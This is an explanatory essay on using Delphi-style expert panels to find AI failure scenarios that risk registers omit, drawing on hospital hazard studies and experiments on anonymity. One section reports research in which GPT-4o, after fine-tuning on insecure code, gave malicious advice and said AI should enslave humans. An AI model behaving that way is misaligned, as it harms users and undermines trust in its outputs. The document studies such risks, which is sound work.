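# Structured expert elicitation for finding AI failure scenarios that risk registers omit

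## Risk registers, failure scenarios and structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation draws judgements from experts by a fixed procedure. The organisers put the same questions to every expert, record the reasons along with the answers, and combine the results by a rule set in advance. Conservation scientists and intelligence analysts use it where data are thin and a decision cannot wait. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the authorities that regulate them, keep lists of what could go wrong, and those lists are incomplete. A panel of experts using this method can search for what is missing and judge how much each missing item matters.

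### What a risk register holds

Risk managers call such a list a risk register. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, a "record of information about identified risks". Public catalogues of AI risks do much the same job, as do the safety frameworks in which AI companies list the dangers they test for, so they count as registers too. ISO's definition covers only identified risks, so a company can fill in every field of its register, keep it up to date, and still have no entry for a danger that none of its staff has described.

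A good risk register entry describes a chain of events. In NIST's example from outside AI, builders cut a fibre-optic cable unprotected by conduit, a data centre loses its connection, and a firm's financial systems go down. This is a failure scenario, with a cause (the digging), a safeguard that fails or is absent (the conduit) and a harm (the outage).

An AI scenario has the same parts. Suppose an AI company uses one model to write software and another to check it for security flaws. Both models were trained on much the same data, and neither recognises one rare type of flaw. The first model writes that flaw into the program that controls access to the company's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The second model passes the program, and the company's engineers have stopped reading anything it passes. An intruder finds the flaw and copies the weights. The cause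 is the first model's inability to recognise the flaw, the failed safeguards are the second model and the engineers, and the harm is the theft.

On NIST's template, which has twelve fields, an entry for this scenario might look like the right-hand column below.

| Field | What the company records there | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and priority | A reference number and a rank | 14; high |
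| Risk description | The scenario in brief | Writing and checking models share a blind spot; a flaw in access control goes live; an intruder copies the weights |
| Category | A theme for grouping entries | Security of model weights |
| Likelihood | The estimated chance, before any response | 2% a year |
| Impact | The consequences, if nobody responds | A hostile group runs the model without safeguards |
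| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | High |
| Response: type, description and cost | What the company will do, and at what price | Mitigate; engineers read every change to access control; two full-time posts |
| Owner | Whoever is accountable for the risk | Head of security |
| Status | Where the work stands | Open |

A less detailed register might list only "theft of model weights". A head of security who read that entry could buy better firewalls and leave the code review unchanged. The register would list the harm but not the failure scenario. A failure scenario missing from the register is called an omitted scenario.

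### Where identification comes in the cycle

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for risk management, describes a cycle in which an organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same stages for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

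In the invented case, identification happens when somebody describes the shared blind spot and enters it in the register. Analysis produces the 2% figure and the account of the consequences. In evaluation, the company compares the result with the level of risk it has said it will accept. In treatment, the engineers go back to reading code, though ISO's term also covers accepting the risk or passing it to somebody else.

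A mistake in identification carries through all the later stages. A scenario that nobody has recorded gets no likelihood estimate and no owner, and a safeguard would stop it only by luck. This is also why Ziosi and colleagues want the register to record, along with the risks, the scope, assumptions and methods of the search and the changes between versions, so that an outsider can see where nobody looked.

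*Risk management* (ISO, 2021), a draft of the vocabulary that accompanies the standard, lists four sources for identifying risks: historical data, theoretical analysis, the opinions of experts and other informed people, and the needs of those affected. Frontier AI has little historical data, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that caught the public's attention over those that were most likely or most severe. Ready-made catalogues of risks help, but they can look more complete than they are, so identifying risks still depends a good deal on expert opinion.

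Experts can fail to supply a scenario because none of them has thought of it, or because one of them knows of the problem, or suspects it, and has not reported it. The second case is a withheld concern. For example, an engineer at the invented company may know that nobody reads the code any more. Better prompts and a wider mix of specialists might help when nobody has thought of a scenario, but they do little for an engineer who is worried about what might happen to her if she speaks.

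### What makes elicitation structured

Organisations often consult experts, but mostly without much procedure. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) say that expert judgements in natural resource management often come from informal and largely untested methods. This is a problem because organisations then use those judgements as if they were measurements. *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement* concludes that expert judgements should face the same scrutiny as any other data. That scrutiny is possible only if people can see who answered which question, in what form and for what reasons, and how the answers were combined into a single result.

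The last step is aggregation. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural aggregation, in which the experts agree on an answer among themselves, from mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines their answers.

The usual behavioural method is a meeting. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three well-known defects of meetings. Whoever talks most has a large influence on the outcome, although Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Much of the talk serves individual or group interests rather than helping to solve the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, adds that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. These defects should be especially damaging when a scenario is rare, because it may have only one advocate in the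 room.

### The Delphi method

Delphi is the best-known attempt to get the benefits of a group without holding a meeting. The RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed it. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment from about ten years earlier, the original report of which had been secret.

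Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to choose the best set of industrial targets for an attack and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the imagined attacker was the Soviet Union, the target was the United States, and the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and the third. Their first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. Brown writes that the ratio was about 3 to 1 by the last round, though the final figures that heise online gives, 167 and 360, would put it nearer 2 to 1. The experts' choices of targets did not converge in this way and had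 only the steel industry in common.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define the method by four features:

- Anonymity among panellists. Each person fills in a questionnaire alone, and the others do not learn whose answer is whose, so an idea has a better chance of standing on its merits.
- Repeated rounds. The panel answers more than once, and a panellist can change her mind without losing face.
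- Controlled feedback. The facilitator, the person or team that runs the panel, decides what passes between the panellists. Often this is only an average; the classical version also includes reasons from those whose estimates lie far from the middle.
- A statistical summary. The group's answer is the mean or median of the individual answers in the final round.

Researchers differ in how they count and apply these features. Dalkey listed three, because he treated repetition and feedback as one. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, a large collection of Delphi studies, ask only for "some degree of anonymity".

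Brown explains the rounds with a question about the world's population in the year 2000. In the first round, each expert gives a number and rates their own competence from 1 to 4. The facilitator then reports the median and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts may revise their numbers and must give reasons. Some, for instance, expect wider use of birth control, while others expect medicine to lower death rates. In the third round, the experts see a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates and criticise those they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they see the counter-arguments and give a final number, and the median of these numbers is the panel's answer.

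In the nominal group technique, members discuss their estimates with one another and then make their final judgements alone. Delphi allows no direct discussion, and Rowe and Wright suspect that this may be the only real difference between the two.

The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: experts investigate a question and answer it privately, discuss it, and estimate again in private, then a formula aggregates the second answers. Its developers call it "Delphi-style" in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, but it always includes open discussion between the two private estimates.

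Roger Cooke's classical model adds test questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. Delphi normally weights all panellists equally.

### Finding scenarios and scoring them

A panel can find scenarios or score ones already written down. Dalkey and Helmer's experts did a little of each when they chose targets and estimated numbers of bombs, but they came close to agreeing only on the estimates.

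The two tasks need different kinds of aggregation. A facilitator can combine seven numbers by taking their median, but combining seven lists of targets means pooling the suggestions, removing duplicates and keeping the rest, including any that came from a single person. Dalkey and Helmer devised their method to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Consensus is a sensible aim when estimating a probability, but it can do harm in a search for omitted scenarios. A facilitator who is looking for agreement will be tempted to drop a scenario that only one panellist knows about, which may be the most valuable thing the panel produces.

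Classical Delphi covers both finding issues and scoring them. Rowe and Wright describe an open first round in which the panellists say which issues matter. The facilitator then merges their answers into one questionnaire, and scoring starts in the second round. Brown describes an early large-scale search for future events at the engineering company TRW, which asked 27 of its technologists to list technical events likely to occur in the next twenty years. The organisers collected the lists by post, compiled them and sent the full list back for each technologist to edit in his own field. They ended with about 400 events and a predicted date for each. More recently, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the IDEA protocol for both finding and scoring. Participants submitted candidate issues, scored them in private, discussed them and scored them again.

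Most of the research on these methods, however, tests only the scoring. Rowe and Wright found that empirical studies of Delphi "invariably use only structured rounds", which means that the researchers wrote the questions and the panel could not add any. Many of the experiments used almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, because the experimenter can look up the answer and measure the error. There is no such answer key for the scenarios that an AI company's register ought to contain. Nobody could tell from the length of TRW's list how many events the 27 panelists had missed. Where Delphi has a good record in scoring, that record is therefore at best indirect evidence that a panel will find what a register omits.

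### Three degrees of anonymity

Writers on Delphi use "anonymous" loosely, so a panellist who wants to keep an answer from an employer should ask what they mean by it. Strictly, an answer is anonymous when nobody, including the facilitator, can link it to a person. It is confidential when the facilitator can make the link but promises not to reveal it, and anonymous to peers when the facilitator can tell who gave it but the other panellists cannot.

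Delphi studies usually offer the last of these, with or without a promise of confidentiality. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) requires only that the facilitator not attribute opinions to individuals when passing them on to the group. Dalkey and Helmer knew who their respondents were, since they interviewed them between questionnaires about how they had reached their estimates.

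The type of anonymity hardly mattered for seven consultants estimating bomb numbers, but it matters a great deal to the engineer who knows that nobody reads the code. Anonymity to peers spares her awkwardness with the other panellists, but if her employer runs the panel, it knows what she wrote. If an outside body runs the panel and promises confidentiality, she depends on that body to be discreet and to keep its files secure. Full anonymity means she doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise, but it leaves the facilitator with no sure way to ask her what she meant or to check that she works where she says she does. An experiment that compares one of these arrangements with signed answers therefore gives little guidance about the others.

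### The steps of a study

A complete study, from the existing register to a revised one, runs as follows:

1. Audit the register and note which scenarios it contains, in what detail.
2. Decide which degree of anonymity to offer, and who will act as facilitator.
3. Recruit the panel.
4. Ask each panellist separately for failure scenarios.
5. Merge duplicates, compare the result with the register and keep what is new.
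6. Have the panel score the new scenarios in rounds, with feedback in between.
7. Aggregate the scores.
8. Estimate how many scenarios the panel has still not found.
9. Enter the new scenarios in the register, each with an owner and a response.

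## What AI risk registers leave out, and why

Auditing the register before the panel meets saves panellists from rediscovering what the company already knows and shows the organisers which kinds of expert they lack. The auditor first writes each entry as a chain of cause, failed safeguard and harm, leaving blanks for anything missing. For example, "Theft of model weights" names a harm but no cause or failed safeguard. She then compares the entries with outside lists, to find categories the register lacks, and with the company's own incident reports. Last, she checks whether an event in one entry could defeat a safeguard that another entry relies on. A register of 50 entries has 1,225 pairs, so in practice she would compare only entries that share a safeguard or a cause.

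Some risks are missing from a register because the company never meant it to cover them. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a company decides at the start to consider only intended uses, nobody will look for misuse later.

The invented company whose two models share a blind spot could have gaps of four kinds:

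- Missing category. The register has no heading under which the scenario would go. The company might list attacks by outsiders and misuse by customers, and have nothing on AI systems that fail together.
- Missing pathway. The heading is there, but this route to the harm is not. The company lists theft of its model weights and describes an intruder who tricks an administrator out of a password. It has nothing about a flaw that one model writes and the other passes.
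- Missing interaction. Two entries look tolerable separately and are dangerous together. Under "checking model misses a flaw", the company has written that engineers read the code. Under "engineers miss a flaw", it has written that the checking model reads the code first.
- Withheld concern. The engineer who knows that nobody reads the code has still not reported it.

A risk that an engineer withholds may also be a category, pathway or interaction that the register lacks. It still deserves separate treatment because someone has already identified it, and an auditor who reads only documents cannot find that out.

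### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest outside list is a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected documents that classify AI risks and copied out the categories and subcategories, as close to word for word as they could, rather than thinking up risks themselves. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by type of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains.

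The figure of 1,725 overstates the number of different dangers, because a danger that thirty documents describe can have thirty entries. For example, "privacy risks" in one document and a leak of sensitive information in another count as two entries.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes how the database has grown with each release. In its *Repository Updates* (2024), the database had 23 subdomains. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* reports the addition of a 24th, on risks from interactions between AI systems.

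| Release | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

(The project's announcements put the last two additions at about 600 and 200 risks, which is rather more than the totals allow.)

The number of risks more than doubled in sixteen months, while the number of subdomains rose by one. This is weak evidence that the categories are nearly complete, because Slattery and colleagues adapted an existing scheme until it could hold all the relevant risks they had collected, and broad headings such as "lack of capability or robustness" fit almost anything. They also collected risks from people who read one another's work, and the repository omits any danger that none of the 74 documents contains.

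The team's search retrieved 17,288 records, but database searching supplied only 21 of the first 43 documents that qualified. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the remaining 9. All 31 later additions came from recommendations, so people suggested 40 of the 74 documents. The team did not repeat the systematic search, so these counts are not a fair comparison of searching and asking. They do show that a careful keyword search missed many documents that experts could name.

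The individual documents are much narrower than the collection, covering 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, and only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, though Slattery and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right split. A company that copied its register's headings from a single published framework would probably miss some categories, and it could find them with little effort by comparing the register with the repository.

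Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The checklist would work less well on the shared blind spot. The scenario touches "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", "overreliance and unsafe use", "lack of capability or robustness" and "multi-agent risks". If the company has some entry under each, an auditor can tick all four and still have no description of the theft. The repository can't supply the missing interaction either, because it doesn't record how one risk affects another. It also has no estimates of likelihood or severity, though MIT researchers have since run a Delphi study of AI risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". That seems fair, and is roughly what the repository's makers intended.

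### Company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks list fewer dangers than risk registers do, but more depends on them because they tie each danger to tests and safeguards. Twelve companies published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six others had promised one but had not published it when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

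The assessors based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, with 10% meaning that the company barely acknowledged the point. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

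The twelve companies' overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. One criterion in that category is whether the company commits to a process for finding risks that nobody has yet listed, for instance by letting testers attack a model without telling them what to look for. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on this criterion. Amazon and G42 indicate that such testing may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a procedure intended to find new kinds of risk.

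A company that matched its peers' best score on every criterion would score 54% overall. The best score on unknown risks is only 10%, so companies have no good example to follow there.

Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas of danger, usually drawn from cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Few companies explain what they left out. Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it finds the research on them methodologically immature, though immature research could equally be a reason to ask experts. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk, and both require that it be measurable. That requirement makes sense for a list of risks to test for, but it is odd for a search for new ones, because there is seldom a way yet to measure a newly identified danger.

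Companies also describe few pathways from danger to harm. Only Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) scored above 30% on risk modelling, which means working out those pathways. Meta's framework comes closest to listing failure scenarios, including one in which an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. The other ten companies mostly list categories, so an auditor who wrote out their entries as chains of events would have to leave many steps blank.

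These scores measure published commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. Anthropic described open-ended attacks on its models in research from 2022, but got no credit for them because it doesn't commit to continuing them in its framework. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report such results. The assessors also scored only whether a process exists, not how good it is. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

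The range of 0% to 10% describes the frameworks of 2025, and companies may have closed the gap since. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. An auditor should therefore check a company's current framework against the same criterion before quoting the old score. However, companies may be reluctant to promise to look for unknown risks, because laws such as California's SB-53 allow fines when a large developer violates its own framework, in SB-53's case up to $1 million.

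### The duty to identify risks in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks with large effects across society. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that could stem from their models, under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic.

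For this list, they must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and what the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel of independent experts tell them. They must also gather information that isn't specific to the model. The Code suggests web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews or panels, and consultations with people the model might affect.

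The Code lists expert panels as one way to search for risks, but a company can comply without holding one. A single meeting of the company's usual advisers would count as a panel. The Code does not specify whether the experts answer separately, who learns their names, or what happens to a scenario that only one of them believes in.

### An incomplete list looks complete

An old experiment about cars suggests that if a company skipped structured elicitation and simply showed its register to a few experienced people and asked what was missing, they would think the register more complete than it is.

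In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches, for a car that fails to start. Its seven main branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a pruned tree, from which the experimenters had removed three branches without saying so. Anyone who fully accounted for the missing branches would have put the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

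Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". For one of the pruned trees, which lacked the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, that share should have risen to 46.8% but rose only to 14%. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but still added only about half of what they should have to "all other problems".

The mechanics obviously knew that cars have ignition systems, and would have said so if asked. The experiment measured how they divided up percentages, not whether they could name the missing branches. It shows that they made too little use of what they knew when a tidy diagram was in front of them. An expert who reads a company's register and finds it "fairly comprehensive" may be doing the same.

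*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People might trust the tree because it seems to come from an authority, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or fail to think of the missing causes. The results mainly supported the third explanation, though uncertainty about the branches also contributed. If that is right, warning panellists that the register is incomplete will not help very much, because it doesn't bring any particular scenario to mind. Panellists would do better to write down their own scenarios before they see the register.

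In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully for what was missing.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a problem to be more important when the branch covering it was split into two. A register with six entries on cyberattack and one on loss of control may therefore make cyberattack look like the bigger danger only because the security team described its risks in more detail.

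### Two teams, two lists

Hospitals have had teams list what could go wrong, which is much closer to what a panel does. They usually use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team breaks a process into steps, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores the failures.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two such teams from two hospitals in one English health service trust. Both teams analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and both divided the process into five main steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Together they found 83 different failures, and each team missed 33 that the other found. A hospital that convened only one team would have had no sign that these failures were missing, because a list of 50 looks thorough.

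In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods in a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which the facilitators ask "what if" questions at each step of the process, such as "What if the clinic did not obtain its list of patients?" Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups met on the same day, with the same facilitators and process diagram.

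| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group gave the highest rating to twelve of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group found only five of these in part and none in full. The study can't show why, because the groups differed in method, members and time. The antibiotic teams used the same method, but their lists still overlapped by only a third. Different people are therefore probably enough to produce different lists, though both studies are small.

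The counts also depend on which risks are treated as the same. When two of the researchers first compared the warfarin lists independently, their agreement was only moderate, and they had to add a category for partial matches. For instance, "unaware of patient transport needs" on one list covers part of "failure to identify special requirements" on the other. A facilitator who merges panellists' scenarios has to make the same judgement many times, and will delete distinct pathways if they define duplicates too broadly.

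Both groups missed some risks. Earlier investigations of the warfarin service had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, especially in communication with family doctors. Neither group said much about these transfers, because the diagram they worked from covered only the service's own responsibilities. Neither mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the format, and left it out of the final list. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

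The antibiotic teams' lists had a similar gap. Shebl and colleagues compared the failures the teams listed with three years of the trust's incident reports, 22 of which were relevant. Nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Staff on any ward would know that patients sometimes miss a dose, so perhaps it seemed too ordinary to mention. A company's auditor can guard against this fairly easily by reading the incident reports before the panel meets. However, staff decide which incidents to report, so the reports have gaps too.

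The researchers also sent the finished analysis to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied. One of them, a consultant, named failures that both teams had missed, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight. One reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who don't join a panel may know of failures the panel misses.

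### A result that researchers did not expect

Hospital staff work with processes that people have run for years, but AI researchers have to anticipate the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. A research team once checked how well they could do this.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics, but when the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. "Model pursues harmful goals" was already a standard category in risk registers, but narrow training on insecure code was not a recognised pathway to it.

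Before publishing, the team that first reported emergent misalignment showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) treat the survey as evidence of a serious gap in the field's understanding.

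One such survey can't show how often results surprise experts, because a rating of surprise is not a probability and a team with a striking finding has every reason to pick a result that will surprise people. The survey still matters to panel organisers because its respondents had an easier task than panellists do. The result was on the list, so they didn't have to think of it, and they still found it implausible. If a panellist had proposed it as a failure scenario in 2024, her colleagues might well have given it a low score, and an organiser who discards low-scoring scenarios would then have discarded a correct one.

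### Which step deals with which omission

Missing categories are the easiest to find. The audit takes an afternoon with the MIT repository and finds those that another list already includes. To find categories that no list includes, the organisers depend on recruitment. People who have worked with the same frameworks tend to think of the same categories, so the panel needs some members who have not used those frameworks. The headings with the thinnest entries in the audit also suggest which specialists to invite.

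An outside list will help little in finding missing pathways, because the register already has the category they belong to and the auditor has ticked it. Panellists have to find these pathways when they write scenarios separately. The hospital studies are the best evidence for having several people or teams do this independently, since in both studies a second list added dozens of items to the first. The fault-tree experiment supports letting them start with a blank page and showing them the register afterwards.

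Interactions are harder to find because a panellist working alone may know only half of the problem. The specialist in code-checking models knows that the model has blind spots, while the engineers' manager knows that the engineers have stopped reading the code. For entries already on the register, the auditor can connect such facts by tracing which safeguards rely on one another. For new scenarios, the facilitator must first merge the panel's answers, and should then send the merged list back and ask which items would make others worse, before any scoring starts. The warfarin study suggests inviting people who work where one team hands over to another, and recording whatever the panel rules out of scope.

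To elicit a concern that people are withholding, the organisers must recruit someone who has it, usually someone inside the company, and offer terms on which that person is willing to write it down. The most important term is the degree of anonymity, which the organisers must settle before they recruit anyone.

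## Experiments on whether anonymity increases disclosure

An engineer who knows that nobody reads the code can leave that fact out of her answers to a panel without anyone noticing. Organisers offer anonymity hoping she will disclose it. Researchers have tested whether anonymity increases disclosure among students, soldiers, police officers and small groups typing at computers. It often does, but the size of the effect varies widely, and sometimes there is no effect.

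Results vary partly because the experiments compared different things. In most of the survey experiments, researchers promised everyone confidentiality and made some people strictly anonymous as well. In most of the group experiments, members either saw one another's names or did not. The survey experiments are therefore a better guide to an engineer's fear of her employer, and the group experiments to her awkwardness in front of colleagues.

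### Surveys on sensitive matters

Ong and Weiss (2000) found the largest effect in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, an experiment on cheating. They gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some of whom answered anonymously and others under a promise of confidentiality. The researchers had independent information about whether 79 of the students had cheated, so they could identify false denials. Among the students who had cheated, 74% of those who answered anonymously admitted it, compared with 25% of those promised confidentiality. Whether students read that a behaviour was common or rare made no difference.

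This design is unusually good because most researchers in the field have to assume that more admissions mean more honesty. But the experiment was small. Only some of the 79 students cheated, and they were divided between two conditions, so the true gap could be much narrower than 49 percentage points.

About a quarter of the cheaters still denied it when nobody could trace their answers. Denial was also common in a comparison by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, cited in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012). Among people with a poor grade average, 83% denied it to a telephone interviewer and 62% denied it online. The comparison tested the way of asking rather than the degree of anonymity, but it suggests that people still want to look good when no interviewer is listening.

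For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) surveyed 611 British military personnel in Iraq in early 2009. The team alternately handed out a form that asked for a name, service number and home address and one that asked for no identifying details. They assured everyone that commanders would not see individual answers. Among those with the anonymous form, 4.8% reported symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), against 1.7% of those who gave their names. The ratio is large but rests on 15 people against 5. For more common mental disorders the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues note that other studies of military personnel had found similar differences for PTSD.

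The form also listed eleven beliefs that might stop someone from seeking help. One of these, "leaders discourage the use of mental health services", criticised superiors and was the closest item in these surveys to a concern about one's own organisation. 9.3% agreed with it anonymously, compared with 4.6% by name. However, there was little difference in answers to "my leaders would blame me" (25.3% and 23.5%) or in answers about harm to one's career. The team tested all eleven statements without correcting for the number of tests, so the doubling could be due to chance.

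Of the 315 people given the anonymous form, 16 left out their sex, while all 296 given the other form stated it. The 16 may have worried that their sex and rank together would identify them, or they may have filled in the form less carefully. A panel organiser who promises anonymity but asks for job title, team and years of service could raise the same worry.

Disclosure also depends on who receives the answers. Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, compared how 90 Australian officers answered the same mental health questions from their employer and then, within six weeks, from university researchers. The officers reported 76.3% as many symptoms to their employer as to the researchers. The figure was 64.9% for constables and senior constables and 81.6% for inspectors and superintendents. Officers with the most severe symptoms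 withheld the most.

Marshall and colleagues call their survey anonymous, but they linked each officer's two sets of answers through staff numbers, so it was confidential rather than anonymous. The officers still told an outside body more than they told their employer. But they all answered the employer's questionnaire first, which may have made them more aware of their symptoms when they answered the second. Only 90 of the 694 officers invited completed both, and the most guarded ones probably didn't take part, in which case the true gap is wider.

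Non-response is a problem for all of these comparisons, and a randomised trial shows how hard it can make them to interpret. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) posted a questionnaire to 324 male American veterans who had served around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for PTSD. It asked about sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health.

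The team randomly assigned the men to three levels of privacy. Some received a questionnaire with a visible code on the front page that staff could trace to them. Others had the code on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The rest returned an unmarked questionnaire in an unmarked envelope and mailed a separate card to show that they had replied.

| | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
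|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56.0% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Reported any sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Reported combat | 90.2% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Had a mental health visit in the past year, according to records | 54.1% | 65.2% | 33.3% |

(All rows but the first are percentages of the men who replied.)

Only reports of childhood physical abuse rose with privacy, from left to right, as all the reports would if more privacy simply produced more honesty. Even that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). Reports of sexual abuse were highest in the middle column, and reports of combat were highest where the men had least privacy.

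The last row suggests a reason. Murdoch and colleagues hid a code for a few broad facts, such as age group and use of veterans' health care, in what looked like a return address. This let them compare the men who replied with those who didn't, even when they could not identify anybody. Different kinds of men replied under different conditions, though the postcard group started with fewer men who had recent mental health visits. The privacy terms may therefore have changed who answered more than how honestly they answered. With 60 to 70 replies in each column, no single figure is very reliable.

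In the same trial, raising the payment from $10 to $20 increased the response rate from 52.8% to 68.1%, a larger effect than that of any change in privacy.

*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments on promises of confidentiality. Stronger promises slightly improved survey response when the questions were sensitive, but did not improve it in general. This is compatible with the cheating experiment, in which three-quarters of the cheaters lied despite such a promise, either because they did not trust it enough or for some other reason.

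### Whether anonymous answers are more accurate

More disclosure does not always mean better information. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) tested accuracy directly in three studies of college students, reported in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the right one.

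Ong and Weiss, by contrast, found that students who had cheated answered far more truthfully when they were anonymous. The results may differ because the questions demanded different things. A student who cheated remembers it and can answer without effort, so the only obstacle to a true answer is the wish to hide it, which anonymity weakens. A question that requires careful recall also takes work, and a person whom nobody can trace has less reason to do that work.

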